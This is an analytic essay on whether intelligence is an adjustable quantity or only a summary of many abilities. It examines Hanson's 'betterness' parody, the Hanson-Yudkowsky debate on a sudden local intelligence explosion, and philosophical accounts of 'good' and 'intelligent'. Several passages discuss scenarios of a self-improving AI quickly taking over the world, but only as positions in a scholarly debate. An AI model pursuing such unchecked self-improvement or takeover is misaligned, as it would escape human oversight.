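# Is intelligence an adjustable parameter of a system, or only a summary or evaluation of what it does?

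## The question and the terms it needs

"Warmer" and "better" are grammatically alike, since both compare things and both come in degrees. Turning up a heater warms everything in a room, because heat flows between the air, the chairs, the walls and the people. Fresher leaves improve tea, new brakes improve a car and keeping promises improves a friendship, but no single control improves all of them, and nobody would look for one.

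"More intelligent" is a comparison of the same form. People apply it to adults and toddlers, to chimpanzees and cows, and to successive versions of a computer program. The dispute is over whether intelligence is a quantity inside a person, an animal or a machine, such that raising it would raise many abilities, or whether people only use the word to sum up or praise many separate abilities, which would have to be improved one at a time. Psychologists have argued about a version of this since the early twentieth century, mostly over how to interpret test scores. The question extended to computers when some writers predicted that a machine could raise its own intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson answered by comparing "intelligence" with "better".

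The answer matters for explanation, because "she solved it because she is intelligent" may identify a cause or may only repeat that she solves such problems well. The psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2019) warn of an "illusion of explanation" when a statistical summary of test scores is mistaken for their cause. The answer also matters for education, where a school may be able to strengthen thinking in general or may have to teach each skill separately. It matters for forecasts about machines too, above all for the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restates the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a machine builds a smarter version of itself, which then builds a still smarter one.

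Such forecasts need not assume that intelligence is one simple quantity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but still argue that machines could outclass humans as thoroughly as humans outclass chimpanzees.

### Four things a general word can be

Some general words, such as "nice", do little more than express approval. A coat is nice if it is warm and fits well, a neighbour is nice if he is friendly, and a day in March is nice if it doesn't rain. "Nice" is an evaluative term, and the things people call nice need not have anything in common except that somebody likes them. Someone who wants to make things nicer has to find out what people want from each of them. Success with the coat gives no reason to expect success with the neighbour, and two people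 may disagree about whether something has become nicer.

A summary index is a number computed from many separate measurements. For its *Better Life Index*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) takes 24 indicators of well-being, such as homicide and long working hours, and rescales each so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. It then averages the indicators within eleven dimensions of life, and the user weights the dimensions by rating the importance of each from 0 to 10. If a user gives 10 to knowledge and skills and 5 to each of the other ten dimensions, knowledge and skills count for 10/60 of the total, about 16.7%, and every other dimension counts for about 8.3%.

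Those weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose country A scores 0.8 on knowledge and skills and 0.5 on everything else, while country B scores 0.5 on knowledge and skills and 0.54 on everything else. B leads by 0.536 to 0.527 with equal weights, but A leads by 0.550 to 0.533 with the user's weights, even though neither country has changed.

A government can raise its country's score by, for example, reducing homicides or shortening working hours. These changes have different consequences, so nobody can predict what will follow from the rise in the score alone. The higher score does not itself improve the rest of life in the country. The psychologists van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), make this point about the Dow Jones average, which results from economic activity and does not cause growth. Kovacs and Conway make it about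 socioeconomic status, which does not cause a high income because income is one of the things it summarizes.

Temperature is also a kind of average, so a number isn't a mere index just because it is an average. The temperature of a gas reflects the energy of motion of its molecules, and many different arrangements of fast and slow molecules give the same temperature. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Jim Woodward defends the idea that large-scale quantities can be causes. He points out that, given the temperature of a gas, further variation in the energies of individual molecules makes almost no difference to its pressure. Temperature is an adjustable parameter, meaning a quantity that something can change as a unit, with roughly the same effects however the change comes about. Someone who warms a kitchen can expect the butter to soften, whether the heat comes from gas,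 electricity or the sun. The OECD's average behaves very differently because the homicide rates and working hours it combines don't interact the way molecules do when they collide and share energy.

A general-sounding word may also turn out to name one component. When people say the power is out, they mean the electricity supply, which the lights, refrigerator and internet router all depend on. Restoring it brings them all back at once, which can look a lot like turning up a parameter. But improving a component helps only where that component was holding things back. Restoring the power makes no difference to a bicycle, which worked without it, and once the supply is adequate, more of it will not make the refrigerator any colder.

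For intelligence, one candidate is working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it, as when someone hears a list of digits and repeats it backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that the overall intelligence score should be read as an index, but they accept that working memory may well rest on brain processes that researchers can identify independently.

### Meaningful, real and adjustable

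Arguments about intelligence often mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the word has a clear meaning, whether it names something real, and whether anyone can adjust that thing.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), where he describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Strength" is a useful word, though it may not refer to a single thing. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on, and these claims will probably all be true or all be false. The same may not hold for Tyson and the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. One might box better while the other lifts more, and then "who is stronger?" has no objective answer. Alexander grants that people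 could fairly abandon the word if arm strength, grip strength and winning fights turned out to be uncorrelated. As long as they are correlated, the word saves a lot of time, whatever the reason for the correlation.

A word can have a clear meaning even if the thing it describes does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists defined phlogiston as a substance that things give off when they burn, but there was no such substance. People have also adjusted things they could not define. They heated their houses for thousands of years without a thermometer or a theory of heat.

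A quantity can also be real and measurable even if no one can change it. The moon's gravity raises the tides, for example, but no one can reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats this as a standard difficulty for theories on which a cause is a means of producing an effect. The entry develops a reply based on what would happen to the tides if something changed the moon's pull, whether or not a human could make that change. On that test, the moon's pull is a cause even though no one can control it.

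A summary index, by contrast, may be easy to raise, but the effects depend on how one raises it. So the claim that nobody knows how to raise intelligence is different from the claim that there is no one thing to raise. A training programme that fails to make people more intelligent could fail for either reason, and its failure alone would not show which.

### What people set and what moves

The dial on a heater is an input that people can set directly. The room's temperature responds to the dial, but how much it responds depends on everything else. With a window open, turning the dial up may have very little effect, and on a sunny afternoon the room warms up even with the heater off.

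People easily switch between the two when they talk about intelligence. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" spent on it. The resources he lists are data and the computation used to train the model and, later, to produce its answers. A company can buy more of these inputs, and Altman expects intelligence to rise in response. Under his logarithmic rule, every tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence.

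Even if the rule is right, it leaves open whether the thing that moves is a parameter or an index. A bigger budget can improve a school's mathematics results, its football team and its lunches, each through different spending, without acting through a single quantity called "school quality". To find out whether such a quantity exists, one would have to produce the same overall improvement by changing different inputs and see whether the same consequences followed each time.

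### Correlation and intervention

Two measurements correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. Statisticians express the strength of the correlation as a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means that high values of one tend to go with high values of the other, and 0 means no such tendency in either direction. Alexander gives 0.76 as the correlation between grip strength in people's dominant and non-dominant hands.

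A correlation between two things is not enough to tell us what would happen to one if someone changed the other. Barometer readings correlate with storms because atmospheric pressure is a common cause of both. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

Pushing the needle is an intervention: a change to one variable that comes from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that keeps watching and intervening apart. He writes *do*(*X* = *x*) when someone sets the variable *X* to the value *x*, and plain *X* = *x* when someone merely observes that value. For the barometer,

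P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm), but P(storm | *do*(reading = low)) = P(storm).

Seeing a low reading makes a storm more likely. Forcing a low reading leaves the chance of a storm where it was.

Interventions are easy to get wrong. If the experimenter looks at the sky before deciding where to put the needle, needle and storm will still go together, because the weather influences the decision. Tossing a coin to decide would break that link. The change also has to work through the variable under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes patients who take an ineffective drug and recover through the placebo effect. They recover because the doctor gave them the drug, even though the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, if a noisy heater wakes a baby, it would be a mistake to blame the temperature.

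People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and statisticians extract a general factor, *g*, from these correlations. But the correlation between scores for vocabulary and for mentally rotating shapes does not show whether vocabulary lessons would help anyone rotate shapes.

### Two informal definitions of intelligence

One common definition of intelligence is average ability over many mental tasks. Hanson uses it, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, contains a similar definition, "doing well at a broad range of tasks".

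The same collection includes Legg and Hutter's own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, a rat or a program. Legg and Hutter had examined more than seventy earlier definitions, and theirs remains a reference point. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Pei Wang followed their lead in a 2019 definition that stresses adaptation to an environment.

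The two definitions can lead to different judgments of the same system. A pocket calculator gets some credit for average ability, since arithmetic is a mental task, but it pursues no goals and is hardly an agent. Both definitions require someone to choose what belongs in the range and how much each item counts. Legg and Hutter (2007) call this weighting problem fundamental in *Universal Intelligence*, and their examples support this. People once considered feats of memory and calculation hallmarks of human intelligence, but these are now trivial for machines. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so they will probably do better on a test that uses odours than on one that uses pictures.

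Both definitions also describe performance and leave open what produces it. The temperature of a gas reflects an average, yet it can be adjusted as a unit because of the way molecules behave. So the word "average" does not show that intelligence is only an index like the OECD's, with no power to change anything. Whether the abilities that make up intelligence behave in a similar way is a question about people, animals and machines that choosing a definition will not settle.

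## Hanson's comparison of "intelligence" with "better", and the replies

Robin Hanson argued against an intelligence explosion with a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines someone discovering the basics of a theory of betterness. This person uses the theory to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself, which speeds up the next round of improvements. After several rounds, this person can build a better business or army than anyone else, and can own or conquer the world if he likes.

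Hanson expects readers to find this silly. "Better" reflects what people want from hair, jokes and weapons, and he sees little reason to think it corresponds to something in the world that anyone could discover. He then argues that people who fear an intelligence explosion tell nearly the same story, because by "intelligence" they mean little more than mental betterness. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

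1. People call a machine, a person or a company intelligent mainly because it is good at a broad range of mental tasks that matter for its goals.
2. An intelligent thing therefore has a great many useful capabilities. It does not have one further capability called intelligence.
3. To make something broadly smarter, someone has to improve many of those capabilities.
4. Theories that help people improve capabilities usually cover a narrow range. Very general and useful theories are rare.
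5. So, without clearer signs that such a theory exists, nobody should take very seriously the fear that it will let one machine suddenly take over the world.

The meaning of the word is not enough to support this argument. Health describes the condition of a person's organs and is not itself an organ, yet a fever weakens nearly all of them at once. The argument therefore depends mostly on Hanson's claim that general theories are rare, which is an empirical claim that he presents as likely.

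Hanson also allows an exception for someone so heavily drugged that they can hardly think, because many of their abilities will return together when the drug wears off. He regards this as the removal of an artificial restriction, and says that beyond such cases it is very hard to improve many different abilities at once. But the example means that some condition of the brain affects many abilities together, at least in impairing them. We can't learn from the parody whether ordinary brains or machines work under similar restrictions that nobody has noticed.

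### Thousands of modules

Three years later, in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), Hanson gave a fuller account of what produces all these capabilities. He was responding to *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local intelligence explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that is at first weaker than a single human but within weeks is strong enough to take over the world.

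According to Hanson, a brain does mental tasks with modules, parts that evolution has honed for particular jobs, and most tasks use many modules at once. Computers also combine modules, but a software module that works in one setting often fails in another, so much innovation consists of writing new modules that closely resemble old ones. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so Hanson concludes that "there's no one place to improve it."

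For example, suppose a mind has 1,000 modules, and its score on any task is the average quality of the 100 modules that the task uses. Improving one module by 10 points raises the score on every task that uses it by 0.1 points. If only a tenth of tasks use it, the mind's average score across all tasks rises by 0.01 points. Raising that average by 10 points would take 1,000 such improvements.

Hanson adds that *g* would appear in people's test scores even if the quality of each module varied independently, because a person would tend to do similarly well on tasks that share modules. Psychologists have developed this idea in "sampling" models of *g*. Hanson repeated the point in his book *The Age of Em*, citing a 2012 study by Hampshire and colleagues as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion,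 from Age of Em* and, in the comments, agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cites often support him less strongly than his brisk summaries suggest.

Even if the modules exist, there could still be one place to improve a mind. All the modules in a brain share a blood supply, and all the modules in a computer program may share a processor. A processor twice as fast would run all 1,000 modules in the example faster. One module might also improve the others, as a general ability to learn would. Hanson rejects this last possibility because he thinks a project could become much better at learning only by getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

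Hanson does not reject the point about hardware. In the same essay he says that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation, because good ideas usually have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. So he accepts that hardware is an input people can increase to improve a great many programs, but he doubts that a single insight or design could do the same.

### New York in the desert

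Eight days after the parody appeared, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson remarked that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

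In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson compares a mind to New York City. A planner could build a city in the desert with better-placed roads and subways than New York's, but Hanson predicts that few people would move there. A city is good because many people do many specific things there, and he thinks a mind is good for a similar reason, because it holds a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. He calls this stock "content" and contrasts it with "architecture", the overall design. Yudkowsky puts more weight on architecture. He guesses that about ten more insights, each as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, might be enough to build a mind.

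In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson supports the city comparison with the history of innovation. Research on economic and technical progress finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Innovations that are more useful and wider in scope are rarer, and they usually require more small supporting innovations. Intelligence covers almost all mental tasks, so an innovation that improved all of it would be among the rarest. Hanson also cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat. Yudkowsky admired the architecture of Lenat's program Eurisko, but Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of content.

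This is better evidence than the parody, because it concerns how improvements have actually come about. Its main weakness is that the innovators stayed the same. As Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, people with essentially the same kind of brain produced all the technological progress in known history. From their record we can learn how often one invention improves many others, but not much about what would happen if someone improved the inventors.

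### A parameter in the brain's chemistry

In the debate, Yudkowsky cited the fact that people's mental abilities are correlated. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson grants the correlation and offers three possible causes: "assortative mating", "task ability complementarities" and "an overall brain chemistry resource parameter". He does not choose between them, but they would have very different consequences for anyone trying to make people smarter.

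Assortative mating means that people choose partners who resemble them in some way. Suppose that people with a gift for words often marry people with a gift for numbers, perhaps because they meet at the same universities. Many of their children will inherit both gifts. The two gifts will then correlate across the population even if they depend on different genes and parts of the brain, and a treatment that strengthened one would not strengthen the other.

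If abilities complement each other, improving one also improves some others, but not all of them. A child who learns to read well can get more out of a mathematics textbook, but learning to sing need not help the child with geometry.

A resource parameter would be something like an energy supply that all the brain's modules draw on. More of it would help with many tasks at once, and it should not matter much whether the increase came from a drug, a gene or a better diet. This would be an adjustable parameter in the sense used here. If it exists, human brains have at least one place where a change would improve many abilities, and Hanson's statement three years later that there is no such place is too strong.

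Still, Hanson has conceded only a limited possibility. More of a resource helps only while the brain is short of it, and if the body could easily supply more without harm, it would be a little surprising that evolution had not already provided it. His main point was that clever people need not have any feature of brain design that other people lack. A brain chemistry parameter is compatible with that, and it gives no reason to expect a long series of further discoveries, each making the next one easier. Intelligence could therefore be adjustable within the human range without leading to an intelligence explosion.

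### Is the comparison with "better" fair?

A commenter on *The Betterness Explosion* objected that the comparison is a straw man. The commenter argued that a general theory of betterness is incoherent because no mechanism could improve tea, cars, planets and girlfriends alike, but that a theory of intelligence could describe mechanisms that support many kinds of thinking, and someone might be able to improve those mechanisms. Hanson answered that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

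The commenter is right that "intelligence" and "better" differ importantly. A person uses the same brain to do arithmetic, read a map and plan a dinner, and it would be strange if these activities shared no mechanisms. The absurdity of a betterness explosion is therefore little reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion. But the commenter shows only that shared mechanisms are possible, and they might explain most of the difference between good and poor thinkers or very little of it.

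### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for large shared mechanisms is a comparison of humans and chimpanzees. He argued at Jane Street that the two lines separated only about five million years ago, which left evolution too little time to build much complex new machinery. The two species have almost the same brain areas, although some are larger in humans. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* puts the human cortex at roughly four times the volume of the chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex at six times. Yet humans have physics, medicine and spacecraft, and chimpanzees don't outperform them in any branch of science. If every ability needed its own improvement, it is hard to see how so many could have improved so much so quickly.

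Hanson's explanation is that humans developed culture. They became able to pass on what they had learned, mainly through language, and each generation could add to it. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species passes a threshold where it has enough to support it, which chimpanzees never reached. He also observes that whatever first distinguished humans did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made the population they could support grow faster, as one would expect if their advantage lay in accumulating discoveries.

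Hanson's further reply is less convincing. He said that most animals refuse to take orders, so chimpanzees may be missing from human workplaces because nobody has domesticated them. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, an ape who grew up among people and picked up skills while researchers were trying to teach his mother, but never became a scientist. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson replied that laboratories have plenty of jobs that don't require much intelligence. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees could not do the other jobs.

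The two accounts are closer than they sound, because on both, a fairly limited change in our ancestors eventually improved almost everything they did. For Hanson, the change was in learning from other people, and the broad improvement came later, as learned content accumulated over thousands of generations. The first people with language, for example, could not do algebra. On his account, a chimpanzee that gained the missing ability could learn many things from a society that already had them, but it would not be good at them straight away.

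Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't decide between these explanations, because the two species differ in brain size, language, hands and social life all at once. Yudkowsky also said that someone who dials 90% of his phone number correctly does not reach 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that in the same way 90% of a human is not 90% of a scientist. This fits poorly with the idea of intelligence as an adjustable parameter. If he is right, the gap between the species may be evidence of a threshold that a mind crosses only when many parts are right together. A mind could have such a threshold without having any quantity that smoothly raises all its abilities.

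### A bundle of correlations

Scott Alexander's defence of the word "intelligence" is more modest. He treats it like "strength", as shorthand for several claims that are usually true together. Einstein was better than a toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading, so he was more intelligent. He was better than Beethoven at physics but worse at composing, so there may be no answer to which of those two was smarter.

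In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander cites the SAT, an American college admissions test, as evidence. Verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 for grip strength. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so one score accounts for roughly half the variation in the other. The remaining variation easily allows for brilliant writers who can't do mathematics. Alexander also mentions Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to be struck either that the best chess player in the world scored no higher or that a man selected only for chess scored so high.

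This is a good answer to anyone who says that "intelligence" is meaningless or merely a compliment. It doesn't show whether anyone can adjust intelligence, as the example of strength shows. Alexander's reasons why people are strong in both arms and legs include that testosterone and steroids encourage all muscles to grow, and that bodybuilders deliberately work on every part of the body. A bodybuilder who exercised only his right hand would mainly strengthen that hand. Steroids and thorough exercise can both make the strength of different muscles correlate, but only steroids act on the muscles together.

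The causes Alexander gives for correlated mental abilities are just as mixed. Better schools teach several subjects, but through separate lessons. Better childhood nutrition and less exposure to lead may help the whole brain. Some people are simply better at taking tests. The figure of 0.72 would be the same whatever the mixture, but policies that worked through different causes could have quite different results.

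Alexander also has an argument that doesn't rest on correlation. He says AI developers got better results from larger networks and more training data than from programming in expert knowledge of each task, and that the larger systems improved at many tasks together. This challenges Hanson more directly, because the developers changed the systems and did not merely compare existing minds. But network size and training data are inputs, and whether they act through one quantity is a separate question.

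### "Because it is intelligent"

The worry that "because it is intelligent" explains nothing also applies to forecasts about machines. In the LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu raises this worry and suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from sentences about future AI. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" then becomes "The AI will invent nanotechnology", and no information seems to be lost. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" also leaves the prediction unchanged.

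Alexander, who then wrote under the name Yvain, replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast is informative, since it might instead have had a head start or lazy competitors. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent tells us that he didn't win through luck, greater numbers or better weapons. Describing the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain would give a deeper explanation, but people often don't need one.

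The comparison works well for the cheetah because anyone can time it on another day, but with the general it risks being circular. Another participant observed that a general who wins four even battles in a row may only be lucky, since one in sixteen equally able generals would do so by chance. Finding out would take evidence from outside those battles, and Alexander suggested the general's grades at West Point or his skill at chess and war games. If such evidence predicts victories, calling him intelligent adds information beyond the list of victories.

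XiXiDu conceded in *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* that the word has some explanatory power, but insisted that it is too vague for estimating how large an advantage an AI would have. That seems right, because calling a contestant intelligent can help explain why they won, but it doesn't let us predict what a given increase in intelligence would do, and a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on such predictions.

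Alexander added that humans did not evolve a module for chess or submarine tactics, yet they easily beat dogs and apes at both. People must therefore be able to put existing abilities to new uses. Hanson can accept this, since he thinks most tasks use many modules, but it makes the idea that every new skill requires new parts less plausible.

### Does an intelligence explosion need a single quantity?

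In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its range of abilities rather than by a single quantity: it far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, which is how the intelligence explosion would start. His definition already included all the others, so he did not have to explain how a machine that was good at design would become good at them.

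The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of the argument that hardly uses the word "intelligence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes it with approval. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name.) Chalmers supposes that people can create systems with greater programming ability than their own, and that those systems can do the same. He also supposes that programming ability will correlate with specific reasoning abilities. If so, and if nothing gets in the way, programming ability will explode and those reasoning abilities will too.

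MIRI was replying to Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who had criticised *Superintelligence* for treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. MIRI denied that Bostrom does this. Bostrom wrote that representing intelligence as one dimension was inessential, and that a profile of many abilities could be used instead. He offered his equations only as illustrations. He also wrote that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might just be a bundle of programs for solving IQ test questions.

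MIRI went further and said it saw no obvious reason to expect that any number would be as informative about AI systems as *g* is about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a single scale. They grant in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that abilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, but they see no reason why those limits should fall close to the human level.

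Hanson's comparison of "intelligence" with "better" does not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, because the idea's defenders can drop the word "intelligence" and talk about programming instead. But they would still face Hanson's doubt about breadth, which would now be a doubt about whether a system that gets better at programming would also get better at everything else.

### Whether the gains spread

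Chalmers says that programming ability will correlate with other reasoning abilities, but his conclusion requires that these abilities keep rising together when a machine deliberately improves its programming ability. A correlation among existing minds does not guarantee that. Even if people who write good programs tend to reason well about physics, a machine might get better at programming through tricks that are useless in physics. MIRI recognises this problem, and one of its five main questions about an intelligence explosion is whether a cascade of improvements would also reach the abilities that people care about more directly, or whether those would lag far behind.

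A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a machine doubles its programming ability *P* ten times, from 1 to 1,024, and its ability in physics grows as *P*ˢ, where *s* measures how strongly the gains spread. (Nobody knows how to measure either ability on such a scale, so this is only an illustration.)

| Spread, *s* | Growth in programming | Growth in physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |
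| 0.5 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 times |
| 0 | 1,024 times | none |

There is an explosion in programming in every row. Only near the top does it look like an explosion in intelligence.

Alexander's example of an explosion assumes a high value of *s*. He imagines steroids in a box with a very tight lid. A person strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger still. The example shows, as he argues, that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea even if intelligence is only a loose bundle of abilities. But steroids strengthen all the muscles. If the box contained a spring-loaded hand exerciser instead, the person who opened it would get better at opening boxes but not at running.

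Speed is the clearest case of an improvement that would help with many tasks. The same program on a faster computer takes less time to do anything that requires only thinking, whatever the subject and whatever made the computer faster. MIRI calculates that an AI working a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. Davis objected that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replied that saving that much time would be an enormous advantage.

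Speed can also feed on itself. Yudkowsky considers researchers who double computing speeds every 18 months and who themselves run on computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the next 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

by which time the speed would, on paper, be infinite. He does not believe the figure, since physical limits would intervene, but he thinks the direction is right. Speed is therefore a good candidate for an adjustable parameter of a thinking machine, though it covers less than people usually mean by "intelligence". It does not help with a problem that the program could never solve, and a physicist who needs a new particle accelerator still has to wait for someone to build it.

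Gains could also reach many abilities without any shared quantity, because a machine that is good at research and programming could improve a thousand modules one after another. A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* made this point to Hanson. If the best human AI researcher has *H* useful insights a week, the first machine to surpass that person might have 10*H* or 100*H*, and it would not matter that each insight was small. Hanson could then be right that there is no one place to improve intelligence, and the overall average could still rise very fast. Some recent forecasts also rest on research ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which William MacAskill co-wrote, starts from AI that can accelerate research and argues that it could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

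Hanson disagrees with this less than his parody suggests. In 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too slow, but he has long accepted that machines could greatly speed up economic growth. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he considers AI the most likely cause of a transition after which the world economy could double every few months, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. He disputes that a single project would get far ahead of everyone else. If better software helps people write better software, it should help the project's competitors nearly as much, and a project that keeps its improvements secret gives up the income it could earn by selling them. This objection doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one quantity, because it concerns who gets access to the improvements.

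## How much of "intelligent" is evaluation

Hanson's parody relies on "better" being empty when nobody has said what should become better. Once someone names the kind of thing, "better" can point to a definite property. For a kitchen knife, that property can be sharpness. A sharper knife cuts onions, bread and tomatoes more easily, however it was sharpened. So a word that expresses what people want can also lead them to an adjustable parameter.

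### Good knives and intelligent dogs

Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) explains why the kind of thing matters. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. They could not discover in this way that it is a good car, because "good" has no definite content until it joins a noun. Geach compared "good" to "the square of": no single multiplier turns every number into its square, since 2 has to be doubled and 3 tripled, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, no one description fits all good things, but given what knives are for, it is a matter of fact whether a particular knife is good.

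Whether "intelligent" applies also depends on the noun it modifies. An intelligent dog need not be an intelligent animal, if the comparison includes chimpanzees. "Big", which Geach put in the same class as "good", works the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal. But size is a single scale, so one ruler can measure both fleas and elephants, while no instrument measures the goodness of both knives and stomachs. Because "big" and "good" both depend on their nouns, the grammar of "intelligent" doesn't tell us which of them it is more like.

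R. M. Hare had defended a different account of "good" in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He held that its descriptive meaning varies, since being sweet and juicy makes a strawberry good but not a car. He thought its evaluative meaning was primary and stayed the same, because calling a thing good always commends it to anyone choosing one. Geach rejected this view, arguing that someone who calls a man a good burglar is not commending him.

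His objection applies at least as well to "intelligent". A detective who calls a burglar intelligent is warning her colleagues that he will notice the alarm and wear gloves. They can use that information whether or not they admire him.

### Describing and praising at once

Some words describe and evaluate together. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick". Someone who calls a farmer cruel, for example, reports that he makes his animals suffer and doesn't care, and also condemns him. The facts limit where the word applies, so disliking a gentle farmer doesn't make him cruel. But Williams doubted that anyone could remove the condemnation and still have a neutral description that covers the same cases. A person who didn't grasp why people condemn cruelty would not know how to apply the word to new examples.

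"Intelligent" looks like a mild case of this. Whether an animal can solve a puzzle is a matter of fact, but people's interests influence which puzzles they count as tests of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, notes that people readily see intelligence in language and tool use but not in an octopus's camouflage, which is also complex and adaptable.

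It can be hard to tell a change in values from a discovery. Many people in the 1970s thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning, but this view lost much of its support after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) presents this as a case of people shifting the standard. But people had also learned that a program can play superb chess and do nothing else. If they had valued chess as a sign of broader ability, this gave them good reason to stop treating it as one.

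Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), focused on the adverb "intelligently". A climber who crosses icy rock intelligently tests her footing, watches for trouble and corrects her mistakes. Ryle denied that she must first think and then climb. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it, that thought would need another, and nobody could ever begin. He also observed that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping perfect time, or a circus seal for doing its tricks without a slip. So when we say that someone acted intelligently, we describe how they acted and what they would have done if conditions had changed, as well as praising the result.

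For Ryle, calling a person intelligent is a little like calling glass brittle. Brittleness is a tendency to shatter, not a hidden part of the glass that makes it shatter. A glassmaker can still reduce it by cooling the glass slowly, so Ryle's account doesn't settle whether intelligence is adjustable. But brittleness shows in only one way and intelligence in thousands, so the different kinds of intelligent behavior could much more easily have separate causes.

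### Which tasks count

A knife's use determines what makes it good, and the rules of chess determine what makes a chess program good. It is less clear what would determine this for a mind. Geach thought the words "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply any standard of goodness, and "system" may be too. Someone has to specify what the system should be good at and how much each task counts.

Suppose that three systems take tests in mathematics, navigation and conversation.

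| System | Mathematics | Navigation | Conversation | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 56.7 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 75 | 86 | 80 |

As with the two countries on the OECD's index, changing the weights can reverse the ranking of A and B. If navigation and conversation share the remaining weight equally, the order switches when mathematics counts for about 38%. Two people can therefore disagree about which ranks higher while agreeing about every fact in the table.

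C beats both of them on every test, so we can rank it first under any positive weights without making a value judgement about the tests. But the size of its lead depends on such a judgement, since C leads A by 16 points with one set of weights and by 23.3 with the other. This matters for forecasts, which usually concern how much more intelligent machines will become.

How to combine the scores is also a choice. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, imagines minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measures their power by multiplying the three. A specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, while an all-rounder with 10, 10 and 10 has 1,000. Someone who thought a mind was only as strong as its weakest ability would rank the all-rounder first, by 10 to 5.

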